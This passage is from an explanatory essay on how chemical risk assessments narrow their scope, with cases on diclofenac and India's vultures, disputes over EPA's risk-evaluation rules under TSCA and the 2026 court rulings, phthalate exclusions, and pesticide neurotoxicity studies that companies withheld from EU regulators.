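The hard part of a cumulative assessment is deciding which chemicals to include. The US Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires a cumulative assessment for pesticides that cause harm by a common mechanism. In 2008, the National Research Council suggested also grouping chemicals that cause the same harm by different mechanisms. For example, it said EPA could assess lead, methylmercury and polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals) together because they can all lower children's IQ.

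EPA's 2025 guidelines recommend that a team first ask whether a cumulative assessment suits the decision and whether the data, methods and money exist to do one. The team then writes a statement of purpose and a summary of the scope. It can start with a crude calculation and go on to more detailed work only if the result is worrying. The crude calculation should include every stressor there is some reason to combine. Poor nutrition or lack of health care may make people more vulnerable to a chemical, and the team can flag these factors in the conceptual model even if it can't quantify them. If the team decides against a cumulative assessment, it should record why.

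One possible reason is a lack of information about the stressors. A community whose pollution nobody has measured may therefore find it harder to get a cumulative assessment than one with good records.

### Diclofenac and the vultures

Diclofenac is a common human painkiller that came on the market in 1973. Indian farmers began giving it to cattle in about 1994, after a patent expired and local companies started selling cheap versions, according to *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* (Frank and Sudarshan, 2024). The drug was safe for the cattle, but farmers left dead livestock in the open for scavengers, and vultures that fed on recently treated animals swallowed the drug with the meat.

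India may once have had more than 50 million vultures. *The Population Decline of Gyps Vultures in India and Nepal Has Slowed* cites road surveys in which the oriental white-backed vulture had fallen to 0.1% of its early 1990s numbers by 2007. Two related species together had fallen to 3.2%.

Scientists at first suspected that a new disease, a build-up of pesticides or even deliberate poisoning was killing the vultures. Oaks, Gilbert and colleagues (2004) reported the answer in *Diclofenac residues as the cause of vulture population decline in Pakistan*. They examined 259 dead vultures and found uric acid deposits, a sign of kidney failure, on the organs of 219. Tests on fresher carcasses found no toxic levels of metals or pesticides and none of the viruses known to damage birds' kidneys.

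The vultures ate mostly dead livestock, so Oaks and colleagues then asked 74 veterinarians and drug sellers which livestock medicines were toxic to kidneys and could be absorbed by mouth. Only diclofenac met both conditions. The researchers found it in the kidneys of all 25 vultures they tested that had died of kidney failure, and in none of the 13 without kidney failure.

Experiments confirmed the link. Three of four captive vultures died within 58 hours of a single dose. Researchers then fed 20 vultures meat from treated buffalo or goats, and 13 died, including all ten that received the highest doses. None of the six birds that ate meat from untreated animals fell ill. The captive birds died with the same kidney damage as the wild ones, which makes this unusually strong evidence of cause.

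The feeding trial could not show how many carcasses in the countryside were dangerous, because some of the meat came from animals slaughtered only four hours after their last injection, when residues would have been high. A modelling study estimated that contamination in fewer than 1% of carcasses could produce a 99.9% decline, because many vultures share each carcass. The European Medicines Agency's *CVMP assessment report under Article 30(3) of Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2014) cautions that the modellers ignored the wild animals vultures also eat, and so overestimated the death rate. Green, Taggart and colleagues (2007), in *Rate of Decline of the Oriental White-Backed Vulture Population in India*, later measured residues in livestock carcasses and described the drug as a major cause of the declines.

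India banned the veterinary use of diclofenac in 2006, and the decline in vultures slowed. The government later banned several other painkillers toxic to vultures, but undercover checks still found banned drugs widely available in pharmacies, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *How does the loss of vultures lead to 500,000 people dying* (2024).

### The deaths that followed

A group of vultures can strip a cow to its bones in 40 minutes. Without them, carcasses rotted in the open or ended up in rivers. The carcasses also fed dogs and rats that spread rabies and other diseases. Frank and Sudarshan tried to estimate how many people died as a result.

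Frank and Sudarshan compared death rates before and after 1994 in districts that had suited vultures and districts that had not. They used maps of the species' ranges because, as they note in their appendix, nobody had regularly counted the birds on a large scale when they seemed too numerous to count. Death rates in the two groups had followed similar trends before the vulture population collapsed. Afterwards, they rose by an average of 4.7% in the vulture districts relative to the others, which amounts to about 104,000 extra deaths a year in a sample of 430 million people.

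The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend if the vultures had lived. Frank and Sudarshan adjusted for weather and regional trends, but something else could have changed in the vulture districts at the same time. The death records they used also miss about half of all deaths. But the comparison districts probably lost some vultures too, which would make the estimate too low. The evidence for a substantial number of deaths is good, though the exact figure is much less certain.

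### Could an assessor have drawn the arrow?

Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci (2026), in *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss*, call the pathway "previously unrecognized" and argue that regulators would have found the harm very difficult to anticipate. Vultures are not among the standard test species, and even a test on a vulture could have been misleading, because the American turkey vulture is relatively insensitive to diclofenac. The drug also breaks down fairly quickly, unlike pesticides such as DDT, whose persistence had made them an obvious worry.

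This argument is convincing about the birds' sensitivity but less so about the pathway. Farmers knew that vultures ate their dead cattle, and regulators knew that drugs leave residues in meat. Oaks and colleagues cite earlier cases in which scavenging birds had died from insecticides and barbiturates used on livestock, including a 1985 report of magpies and hawks killed by an insecticide applied to cattle. A 1983 study had found that a related painkiller raised uric acid in hens. An assessor who asked what happens to a treated cow that dies could probably have identified the pathway from carcass to vulture in the early 1990s.

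Screening might still have removed this pathway. Few treated animals die soon after an injection, so an assessor could have called the exposure negligible, and a rule that considered only the extent of exposure would have supported that decision. It would have been a mistake, because a very small share of carcasses may have been enough to cause the harm. To find out, someone would have had to give the drug to vultures. Regulators cannot test every chemical on every species, but a small trial would have been feasible here because the pathway involved a limited number of livestock drugs and a few birds that depended on carcasses. Probably no one would have paid for such a trial while vultures were so common.

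An assessor would have found it much harder to link vultures to human deaths. The people who died of rabies had not taken in any diclofenac from the carcasses, so the five-part pathway would not have included them. The assessor would have needed a separate hypothesis about how vultures benefited public health.

Italy authorised diclofenac for livestock in 1993, and Spain authorised two products in 2013, nine years after the Pakistani findings. When the European Commission asked about the danger to vultures in 2014, the European Medicines Agency found that its guidelines for assessing veterinary drugs had no scenario for scavengers feeding on the carcasses of treated animals. Its committee improvised a method and reported about four months after the request.

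The European Medicines Agency's *Opinion of the Committee for Medicinal Products for Veterinary Use* (2014) describes three ways diclofenac could reach scavenging birds: slaughterhouse waste, carcasses that farmers take to feeding stations, and carcasses they leave in pastures. The committee excluded slaughterhouse waste because farmers must wait 12 days after treating a pig and 15 days after treating cattle before slaughter, and residues fell below the level it judged safe for vultures within 9 and 10 days, respectively. It kept the other two pathways because the waiting period offers no protection when an animal dies the day after an injection. Nobody had reported a vulture killed by the drug in the European Union, but the committee treated the lack of reports as a major gap in the data rather than as evidence of safety.

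The committee did not recommend a ban or choose among the other possible measures. Withdrawing diclofenac would have made the risk from approved veterinary products negligible, but farmers might have turned to similar painkillers. The committee noted that nobody knew how toxic most of these were to scavenging birds. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci name two, ketoprofen and nimesulide, that are also highly toxic to the Asian vultures and their close relatives.

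## Narrowing by request: who sets the question

The European Medicines Agency studied diclofenac and vultures in 2014 because the European Commission asked it to. Many assessments start with a request from outside the assessment team, perhaps from a public body that wants advice or a company that wants permission to sell something. Narrowing by request happens when that party asks about less than the decision depends on.

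A narrow scope can be appropriate when it is tailored to the decision. If a regulator has to decide whether farmers may spray a fungicide on wheat, assessors can reasonably ignore its use on grapes. The same scope would be too narrow if the regulator then approved the fungicide for every crop, or if the workers who spray the wheat also spray grapes and nobody added up the two exposures. To judge whether a scope is too narrow, a reader has to compare the question with the decision it served and find out who had the power to ask for more.

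### Mandates, applications and requests

EFSA works largely from mandates, which are formal requests for a scientific opinion. The European Commission sends most of them, but the European Parliament and member states can too. Each mandate comes with terms of reference that set out the task, and EFSA prints them in the opinion so that readers can compare the answer with the question. In 2012, for example, the Commission asked about the risk to bees from three neonicotinoid insecticides used as seed treatments and granules. EFSA reported on those uses in January 2013 and on sprays in 2015, after a second request.

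The requester can widen a mandate by amending it or sending another. EU food law also lets EFSA propose changes to an unclear request and open an inquiry on its own initiative.

Under EU pesticide law, a company that wants approval for an active substance, the ingredient that kills the pest, proposes one or more "representative uses" and submits a dossier on them. Each use specifies a crop and how farmers will apply the product. Regulators can approve the substance if at least one of these uses meets the safety criteria. EFSA's 2023 review of the weedkiller glyphosate covered 23 uses that the applicants had proposed and found a high long-term risk to mammals in 12 of them. The EU renewed the approval later that year.

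After a substance is approved, national authorities must still assess each product containing it, and the product's intended uses, before it can be sold. They can therefore examine crops that the applicant left out of the EU dossier. The Commission can also attach conditions to an approval or reopen it. Representative uses are therefore mostly a form of tailoring, though they work less well for harms that depend on all uses combined, such as the total amount of a pesticide that reaches a river.

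In the United States, a manufacturer can ask EPA to evaluate a chemical under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main federal law on industrial chemicals. According to EPA's *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2025), a proposal to change the agency's rules, from 2017 a company could limit the information it submitted to the uses that interested it. Once EPA granted the request, it had three years to complete the evaluation and only months to identify the remaining uses and missing data.

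In 2024 EPA required companies requesting an evaluation to search public sources and question their suppliers and customers, so that a request would cover every use of the chemical. The 2025 proposal would remove most of that duty. EPA argued that it is responsible for identifying the uses, and that a company should not have to supply information about industries that neither it nor its customers work in. EPA could take up to a year to gather the missing information before starting the evaluation.

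This is a sensible division of labour if EPA fills the gaps. In the same document, however, EPA proposed to regain the power to leave uses out. An agency short of time might then find the manufacturer's requested scope the easiest to complete.

### From the 2016 amendments to the first ten evaluations

When Congress passed TSCA in 1976, tens of thousands of chemicals were already on the market, and the law did not require EPA to assess them. EPA assessed only a handful before 2016, mostly for particular uses such as stripping paint or degreasing metal. Congress amended the law that year to require EPA to work through existing chemicals by priority and finish each evaluation in three years, or three and a half with an extension.

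In each evaluation, EPA must determine whether the chemical presents an unreasonable risk "under the conditions of use", without considering cost. The law defines conditions of use as the circumstances, "as determined by the Administrator", in which the manufacture, processing, distribution, use or disposal of the chemical is intended, known or reasonably foreseen. Most of the later dispute is about the two quoted phrases.

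EPA's first rule under the amendments, in 2017, called for a separate decision on each use. In the preamble, EPA claimed discretion to leave out uses with little exposure, such as those where the chemical stays inside closed equipment. It also left out "legacy uses", where a product such as asbestos pipe wrap remains in place after companies have stopped making the chemical for that purpose.

The Sierra Club and ten other groups challenged the rule. According to Courthouse News' *EPA Can't Ignore Past Uses of Chemicals in Risk Reviews*, they said EPA's original January 2017 proposal had met the law's requirements. EPA changed course that spring, after the new administration appointed a former advocate for the chemical industry.

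EPA made another large exclusion in 2018. After publishing final scopes for its first ten chemicals, it issued a document titled "Problem Formulation" for each one. These documents removed many of the general public's exposures through air, water and land, on the ground that other EPA laws already covered them or could do so. In the finished evaluations, EPA treated drinking water as covered even for some chemicals that it did not regulate in drinking water and had only listed as candidates for regulation.

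In November 2019, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that EPA could not exclude legacy uses and their future disposal under the 2017 rule, because they plainly fall within the definition of conditions of use. EPA could still exclude waste that people had already thrown away. The groups had also argued that EPA would leave out other uses and judge each use in isolation. Courthouse News reported that the judges found these claims too speculative to decide, because nobody yet knew how EPA would carry out its evaluations.

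EPA completed the ten evaluations between June 2020 and January 2021. For methylene chloride, a widely used solvent, it examined 53 uses and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of them, according to Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*. EPA's scientific advisory committee criticised the missing pathways. In June 2021, under a new administration, EPA stopped excluding them and developed a quick method for screening the exposure of people who live beside chemical plants. It used the method on six of the ten chemicals. For most of the ten, it also replaced the separate verdicts on each use with a single verdict on the chemical, and said that this required no new analysis.

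### The 2024 rule and the proposal to reverse it

EPA wrote these changes into a new rule in May 2024. It had received 30,434 comments on its draft, of which 30,323 were copies of form letters and 90 were unique and relevant. The rule required evaluations to cover all conditions of use and all relevant exposure pathways, including those that other federal laws regulate. Each evaluation would end in a single risk determination for the chemical.

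Both unions and industry sued. As Mondaq's *EPA Argues For Remand Of Final Rule Amending Risk Evaluation Framework* reports, three worker organisations objected that EPA might still consider protective equipment when judging the risk to workers. Two chemical trade associations argued that covering every use and giving a single verdict made a finding of unreasonable risk more likely. The administration changed again in January 2025, and in March EPA asked the court to send the rule back to the agency. The court put the case on hold in April, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Tracker*.

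In May 2025 the Center for Environmental Accountability, an advocacy group that took industry's side, sent EPA its *Petition for Reconsideration of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's Procedures* (2025), a formal request to rewrite the rule. The petition asked EPA to confirm its power to choose which uses an evaluation covers, to set a minimum exposure below which a use could be excluded, and to give a verdict on each use. It also asked for a clear route for manufacturers and other interested parties to write and submit draft evaluations. Two months earlier, EPA had announced its plan to reconsider the rule, so the petition did not start the process. In its September 2025 proposal, EPA agreed with much of the petition, but on the minimum exposure it only asked for comments.

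| | First ten evaluations | 2024 rule | 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses examined | EPA claims discretion to exclude some | All | EPA may exclude some |
| Pathways examined | Excludes many that other EPA laws cover or could cover | All relevant ones | EPA may exclude negligible ones and those other EPA programmes address |
| Verdicts | One for each use | One for the chemical | One for each use |
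| Protective equipment | EPA assumes workers wear it in many uses | EPA does not count equipment it merely assumes | EPA weighs evidence that workers do or do not wear it |

The first and third rows are separate questions, though people often argue about them as one. Only the choice of uses and pathways changes the scope. EPA could examine every use and still judge each one separately, or it could examine only a few and give a single verdict on the chemical.

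### Which uses and pathways to examine

The textual argument depends on a provision that requires EPA to publish the hazards, exposures, conditions of use and susceptible groups it "expects to consider". Under EPA's 2025 reading, the agency first decides whether an activity is a condition of use, and then whether it expects to consider that activity. EPA (2024) had rejected the second step. It read "as determined by the Administrator" as allowing EPA to judge whether a use exists, and "expects to consider" as meaning only that a scope may change as the work proceeds.

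The earlier reading seems stronger because "expects to consider" applies to hazards and susceptible groups as well as to uses. If the phrase lets EPA drop a known use, it presumably also lets EPA drop a known harm or group of people. EPA wrote in the preamble that it would not generally intend to exclude circumstances with the greatest potential for risk, but the proposed rule does not contain such a limit.

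The 2025 reading has some support in practice. EPA has always left out most accidents, spills and extreme weather, and under the 2024 rule it would consider them only if they were regular or predictable. In May 2025 it denied a petition about hydrogen fluoride, mainly because the petitioners' case depended on accidental and catastrophic releases. EPA now cites this history as evidence that it has some discretion over exposures. Under both administrations, an evaluation could therefore leave out the event that a plant's neighbours may fear most.

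EPA's practical argument is that it needs the power to drop trivial uses because Congress set short deadlines, thousands of chemicals are waiting, and time spent on trivial uses delays work on dangerous ones. There is good evidence that EPA is late. National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported in June that the agency was falling further behind and was under a court order to finish ten evaluations by December 31, 2026.

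That evidence does not show that broad scopes caused the delay. EPA excluded many pathways from the first ten evaluations, and most of them still missed their June 2020 deadline. The agency also faced possible budget cuts in 2026 and the expiry of its power to collect fees. The 2024 rule already let EPA save time by assessing minor uses briefly and qualitatively and reserving detailed modelling for the uses that mattered. A brief assessment takes longer than an exclusion, but it leaves a record of why EPA thought the use was minor.

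By-products, which factories may create unintentionally while making another chemical, are a harder case because assessors can evaluate them either on their own or with the chemical whose production creates them. EPA wants to choose between the two. It first left by-products out of its evaluation of 1,4-dioxane and later included them. Moving a use to another evaluation is reasonable if EPA has scheduled that evaluation and finishes it, but until it does, nobody has assessed the risk.

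EPA argued that where laws overlap, one office should not repeat another's work. If the Clean Air Act programme already manages a pollutant, EPA reasoned, a second full assessment of the same air would waste money. TSCA also directs the Administrator to coordinate action under the laws that EPA administers. In the 2024 rule, EPA did not dispute the need for coordination but moved it to a later stage. It said it would use another programme's findings as evidence, and would decide which law could best control a risk only after identifying that risk.

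The argument from overlap is good where another programme has assessed the same chemical for the same people and keeps exposure below a level that would also satisfy TSCA, but it is much weaker where another programme could act and hasn't. The 2025 proposal would cover both cases, since it lets EPA set aside pathways that other offices "could" assess and manage more efficiently. Each programme may then leave the exposure of people living beside a plant to another programme.

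Those who want a full scope also point to combined exposure. EPA noted that several uses with low exposures can add up to an unreasonable risk. A threshold for trivial uses does not easily answer this objection, because an assessor cannot know that a small exposure is trivial without some idea of the others. The objection is weaker for a use that causes practically no exposure.

### One verdict or one for each use

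The same sentence of the law again supports both sides. EPA must decide whether "a chemical substance" presents an unreasonable risk "under the conditions of use". In 2024 EPA stressed the first phrase and concluded that the determination applies to the chemical as a whole. The Center for Environmental Accountability stressed the second and cited another provision, which refers to the risk from the manufacture, processing, distribution, use or disposal of a chemical, "or any combination of such activities". Congress also gave EPA tools to restrict a particular use, which suggests that it expected EPA to know which uses were dangerous.

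DINP, a chemical that softens plastic, shows what was at stake for companies. EPA evaluated it at manufacturers' request and in January 2025 found an unreasonable risk in 4 of 47 uses. Those 4 uses made up about 3% of US production volume. Because the rule required a single verdict, EPA declared that DINP presented an unreasonable risk, and all 47 uses moved to the stage where EPA considers restrictions. EPA later said that this probably gave the chemical an undeserved stigma.

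A single verdict will nearly always be unfavourable if a chemical has many uses and one failure is enough. Suppose each of 47 uses had a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure would be:

1 − 0.95⁴⁷ ≈ 0.91

This is only an illustration, because real uses are not independent, but it shows how the public can learn very little from a verdict even when the analysis behind it is sound. The 2024 rule was meant to correct this by requiring EPA to name the uses that "significantly contribute" to the risk. EPA also insisted that it would restrict only what it had to. Companies replied that nobody had defined "significantly contribute."

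The best argument for a single verdict is combined exposure, because EPA could clear a solvent for use at work and at home even though the total was unsafe for someone who did both. EPA replied in 2025 that it could still find that a combination of uses presents an unreasonable risk. That is correct, but the law only requires EPA to say whether it considered combined exposure and why, so separate verdicts protect that person only if EPA does the extra analysis. A single verdict would also miss the combined risk if EPA had left one of the uses out of the scope.

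The form of the verdict also affects state law. When EPA formally decides that a use does not present an unreasonable risk, states generally lose the power to restrict that use. Separate verdicts can protect companies from state restrictions sooner. EPA thought only the timing would differ, and doubted that many states would act in the interval. The protection extends only to the uses, hazards and exposures that EPA has covered, so companies have a reason to want some uses kept in the scope.

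### What workers wear

Assuming that workers wear protective equipment can change the result of an evaluation so much that the two sides have fought over it as part of the same dispute, even though it does not change which uses EPA examines. In the first ten evaluations, EPA assumed for many uses that workers had suitable respirators or gloves and wore them properly. EPA abandoned the assumption because equipment may fit badly, some employers break the rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, and some workers are not covered by those rules. Many of OSHA's exposure limits date from the 1970s.

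Industry objected that EPA would be estimating exposures that hardly anyone experienced. If nearly all workers in a plant wear respirators, an estimate that assumes no respirators overstates their risk and could lead to needless restrictions. The 2024 rule let EPA consider evidence of actual practice, but its text referred specifically to workers without effective protection, and EPA later called it biased towards evidence of failure.

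A risk assessment can mislead if it assumes that all workers wear protective equipment or that none do. An assessor could instead report exposure both with and without equipment, and estimate how many workers are in each group. A risk manager could then see how much workers' safety depends on employers following the rules.

### The 2026 court decisions

On May 13, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on EPA's regulation of decaBDE, a flame retardant that manufacturers have used in electronics and in car and aircraft parts. DecaBDE persists in the environment for a very long time and accumulates up the food chain. EPA had banned most manufacture and sale but had done little or nothing about recycled plastic, waste disposal, wastewater from many facilities, and sewage sludge that farmers spread as fertiliser. The court found that EPA had not justified any of these omissions.

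For waste, EPA had relied on a separate federal law on rubbish and hazardous waste. Judge Ronald Gould (2026), in *Alaska Community Action on Toxics v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, wrote that EPA could not escape its duties under TSCA "merely by invoking" compliance with another statute. The waste law did not cover decaBDE emissions from incinerators that burn "non-hazardous" waste, or from construction landfills and certain small landfills, and EPA had not discussed these gaps.

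The wastewater finding shows how a narrow source of data can lead an agency to overlook an exposure pathway. EPA had cited reports of "zero releases" to water, but these came from a limited set of self-reporting facilities. EPA had not addressed the substantial discharges that Washington State had documented from several kinds of facility. For recycled plastic, EPA said testing would cost too much. One of the two studies behind its estimate concerned lead and phthalates in children's products, and EPA had not considered a scanning method that cost about a tenth of its average figure for laboratory tests.

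EPA had also argued that decaBDE levels in sludge and recycled plastic were low. Gould rejected this argument because Congress had singled out decaBDE and similar chemicals for fast action without a risk evaluation, and had ordered EPA to reduce exposure as far as practicable. In an ordinary evaluation, a low level can still support a finding of low risk, so the decision does not settle what an evaluation must include. Its reasoning about other statutes may still apply to ordinary evaluations, since an assessor who cites another law as a reason to drop a pathway ought to check what that law covers. The court left the existing restrictions in force and issued an amended opinion on July 7.

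On September 15, 2026, the Fifth Circuit sided with industry in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA* and struck down the 2024 restrictions on methylene chloride, which had banned 40 uses and imposed workplace controls on 13 more. According to National Law Review's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA*, the judges held that TSCA requires a separate determination for each use, based on the law's repeated references to conditions of use and its provisions limiting state regulation. They also noted that EPA's own rules had required separate determinations when it evaluated the solvent.

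The court also held that EPA must consider protective equipment where its use is part of normal working conditions, and that EPA lacked evidence that workers went without it. It found the science behind the new exposure limits inadequate. EPA had set an eight-hour limit of 2 parts per million, compared with OSHA's 25. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's Methylene-Chloride Risk-Management Rule Under TSCA* adds that the court denied a Sierra Club petition for stronger protections.

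Industry clearly won *East Fork* by number of verdicts, although the decision binds only courts in that circuit. The case gives much less support to the claim that EPA may leave uses or pathways out of an evaluation, because the evaluation at issue had examined 53 uses and the holdings concern how EPA judged and regulated them.

EPA sent its final rule to the White House for review on November 4, 2026. Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026) predicts that the rule will require separate verdicts and change how EPA treats protective equipment. The review was still going on November 23, and EPA had not published the rule by early December. White House reviews can take up to 90 days, or longer if extended. Until EPA publishes a replacement, the 2024 rule remains on the books, although it conflicts with the Fifth Circuit's reading of the law.

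### Phthalates and the limits of the statute

Some exclusions are outside EPA's control. In January 2026 EPA announced final evaluations of five phthalates, chemicals that manufacturers add mainly to make plastics flexible. It found that all five presented an unreasonable risk because of specific uses. Mondaq's *EPA Completes Risk Evaluation For Five Phthalates* gives the number of uses behind each finding.

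| Phthalate | Uses with unreasonable risk to workers | Uses with unreasonable risk to the environment |
|---|---|---|
| BBP | 2 | 7 |
| DBP | 5 | 1 |
| DCHP | 2 | None listed |
| DEHP | 10 | 20 |
| DIBP | 4 | 7 |

The evaluations did not analyse exposure from food, food packaging, cosmetics or medical devices. Congress excluded foods, food additives, cosmetics and medical devices from TSCA's definition of a chemical substance, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates them under a different law. EPA also left out other consumer products regulated by the FDA or the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

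This differs from narrowing by request because no manufacturer or EPA official chose it for these chemicals, but it can affect readers in much the same way. EPA reported finding no products, among the consumer uses it evaluated, with exposure levels that caused an unreasonable risk to the general population. That finding doesn't cover the phthalates people take in with their food or those hospital patients can receive from plastic tubing, but a reader could easily take it to mean that phthalates in everyday life are safe. The FDA can assess those sources under its own powers, but only Congress can bring them within a TSCA evaluation.

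## Narrowing by access and by convenience

Congress excluded phthalates in food from EPA's evaluations. Assessors also leave out harms and pathways that the law allows them to examine, either because they cannot see the data (narrowing by access) or because nobody has an easy way to measure them (narrowing by convenience).

### Telling them apart

An assessor can work out whether access or convenience kept an item out of the scope by asking what would bring it in. If the item would be included once someone handed over existing data, the obstacle is access. If no such data exist, but the item would be included if there were a cheap, accepted test for it, the obstacle is convenience. If neither would make a difference, the item was probably left out because of the request, the law or a judgement that the risk is negligible.

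A pesticide assessment may leave out damage to children's brains because the manufacturer hasn't shared a relevant rat study, or because the study costs too much and nobody has done it. A duty to disclose would solve the first problem, but the second requires someone to pay for the test or invent a cheaper one. It can be hard for outsiders to tell which problem they have, because they see no study in either case.

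### What regulators must look for and can demand

US chemicals law requires EPA to consider "reasonably available" information. Under EPA's rules, this means information that the agency has or can reasonably generate, obtain and synthesise within the deadline for the evaluation. It includes trade secrets, which EPA can use without publishing them. EPA therefore can't rely only on published papers or what a company chose to send, but it doesn't have to fill every gap. For example, a standard rodent cancer study takes about two years of dosing, plus time for planning and analysis, so it hardly fits into a three-year evaluation unless EPA orders it well in advance.

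EPA can require companies to submit unpublished health and safety studies and to run new tests. Before 2016, it needed a formal rule to require a test, and it first had to show either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that companies made it in large quantities. Showing a possible risk could require the same toxicity data that EPA was trying to obtain. Since the 2016 amendments, EPA has been able to order a test when it needs the result for an evaluation, but it must explain the need and avoid unnecessary tests on vertebrates.

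Even when regulators have the legal power to demand data, an assessment can take years. In the European Union, companies seeking approval for a pesticide must supply the data, and regulators can approve a substance on condition that the company sends "confirmatory information" later. For 27 substances, regulators asked for information on what drinking-water treatment does to pesticide residues. The requests depended on guidance for assessing this pathway, which EU regulators endorsed only in March 2024. By the deadline of March 20, 2026, companies had sent the full data for eight substances and asked for more time for the other 19, according to the Commission official Williams (2026), in *Regulation 1107/2009*. National assessors need not evaluate partial data as they arrive, according to the minutes of EFSA's *35th Pesticide Steering Network meeting* (2026).

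Sometimes regulators do not have a full list of the chemicals to ask about. Pesticide products contain co-formulants, which are ingredients other than the active substance. Williams reported that the Commission was still assembling an EU list of them from data sent by nine member states and EFSA. A merged version had about 3,000 entries, which the Commission reduced to about 2,200. The EU's General Court has held that member states must demand toxicity data for co-formulants, according to the campaign group PAN Europe's *EU Court rulings should lead to better regulation of pesticides*.

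### The missing brain studies

In 2001 Syngenta sponsored a rat study to test one salt of the weedkiller glyphosate for developmental neurotoxicity, which is harm to the developing brain. Mie and Rudén (2022) reported in *What you don't know can still hurt you* that the study showed changes in the young rats' activity, but that the EU authorities never received it. The two researchers then checked how common such omissions were.

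In *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*, Mie and Rudén (2023) began with studies that companies had submitted to EPA. They found these in four collections, including an EPA toxicity database, and added three from other sources. They kept only full studies that followed an official test guideline and dropped pesticides without a publicly available EU application file, which left 35 studies. They looked for each study in the most recent EU file for the same pesticide. If it was missing, they searched assessment reports, consultation records and expert minutes to see whether the authorities had learned of it some other way.

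Of the 35 studies, companies had included 26 and left out nine (26%). The researchers found no justification for any of the nine omissions. Bayer and Syngenta had each sponsored three of the missing studies. The method could not detect a study that a company had withheld from both EPA and the EU. Also, 35 studies of one kind of harm are too few to estimate how often companies withhold pesticide studies in general.

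Some of the missing studies affected the doses that regulators consider safe. When EU assessors obtained the two studies of the insecticide abamectin, EFSA based its daily and short-term limits on delayed sexual development in young rats. Farmers may have to restrict or stop some uses, such as spraying apples, because people could exceed the new short-term limit. For four other pesticides, the researchers compared the missing study with the point of departure for an existing EU limit. The figures are in milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day.

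| Pesticide | Point of departure for the EU's short-term limit | Highest dose without harm to offspring in the missing study |
|---|---|---|
| Fluazinam | 7 | 2 |
| Glyphosate (missing study used the trimesium salt) | 150 | 10 |
| Pymetrozine | 10 | Below 8.1 |
| Pyridaben | 5 | 2.2 |

If regulators adopted the lower dose and kept the same safety factors, the short-term limit for fluazinam would fall to less than a third of its present value. The glyphosate comparison is weaker because companies no longer sell the trimesium salt, and the European Chemicals Agency said it could not tell whether the salt or impurities had caused the effects. Mie and Rudén think the agency mistook the water in the sample for an impurity.

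Three of the nine missing studies influenced a regulatory decision once the authorities saw them, and four more might do so. One made no difference, and Mie and Rudén knew too little about the last to judge its effect. The full reports also matter because regulators often interpret the results differently from the company's laboratory. In four of the six cases that Mie and Rudén could compare, regulators set the highest dose without harm lower than the laboratory had.

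Syngenta told AFP that it had complied with all EU data requests and had produced the studies to meet US requirements (*Firms withheld pesticide toxicity data from EU*, 2023). Bayer's *Public Statement on Developmental Neurotoxicity Studies* also denies any breach. It argues that EU regulators could already assess harm to the developing brain from the studies they had, and that the missing ones could not have changed the assessment. Bayer says that laboratories finished two of the missing studies after it had applied for EU approval, and that it passed all its studies to the company AMVAC when it sold those two pesticides in 2010.

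This defence is partly convincing. The renewal files that lacked the two studies came from AMVAC, and Mie and Rudén acknowledge that EU assessors had evaluated one of them, on ethoprophos, in 2005. EFSA found that the other, on fenamiphos, showed no effects on brain development apart from changes in a blood enzyme at the highest dose. But timing cannot explain Bayer's third omission, a 2005 study of fenamidone that was missing from its own application years later. Bayer says EU rules did not require that study and that the company had told the authorities it existed.

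The legal question is whether a company may leave out a study it was not required to do. Since 1991, EU rules have required a "full and unbiased report" of the studies conducted, or a justification for leaving information out. Mie and Rudén interpret this to include every completed study, whatever its results. The Commission also concluded that Bayer and Syngenta had breached their obligations, according to Chemistry World's *Finding the line between commercially sensitive information and public and environmental protection*. Mie and Rudén's interpretation seems right, because if companies could decide which optional studies were relevant, regulators would have no way to check their judgement.

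Since March 2021, companies have had to notify EFSA of new safety studies before or when they start, so regulators can notice if a company does not submit the results. The rule does not cover older studies. Mie and Rudén suggest comparing EU files with those in other countries and with the study lists that government inspectors see at test laboratories. They also suggest that regulators commission the tests and charge companies for them. Comparing records would be easier and would help find older studies that companies did not submit. Commissioning tests would also reduce companies' influence on how laboratories design and report new studies.

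### What a standard test decides in advance

A test guideline is a published protocol for a laboratory study. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, issues many of the guidelines that chemicals regulators use. An assessor who chooses a guideline also accepts the species, duration and outcomes it specifies.

Under the guidelines for developmental neurotoxicity, laboratories dose female rats daily during pregnancy and nursing, then examine the offspring's brains and test their movement, startle reflex, learning and memory. Mie and Rudén note that these tests cover only a few kinds of behaviour, so a chemical could affect others undetected. Rat brains also develop on a different schedule relative to birth than human brains do, and people have sometimes proved much more sensitive than rodents.

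The test for developmental neurotoxicity is expensive and uses many animals, and by one estimate laboratories had used it on only about 165 chemicals by 2020. EU safety requirements did not cover this harm when Bjørling-Poulsen, Andersen and Grandjean (2008) reviewed the evidence in *Potential developmental neurotoxicity of pesticides used in Europe*. Under the rules for applications since 2014, regulators may require a test if other studies or the way the pesticide works suggest a problem. An assessment can therefore omit the harm because a company withheld a study or because nobody paid for one.

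Ecological tests require larger extrapolations between species. When EPA assesses a pesticide's effects on wildlife, it uses the laboratory rat to represent mammals in general. It selects the result for the most sensitive species tested in each broad group, and it can use acceptable data on other species if they exist. But assessors have no reason to expect such data in a standard file.

### Neonicotinoids and bees

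Neonicotinoids are insecticides that act on insects' nerves. Farmers often sow seeds coated with them. The growing plant takes up the insecticide, which protects it from pests without spraying. The EU approved the neonicotinoids clothianidin from August 2006 and thiamethoxam from February 2007.

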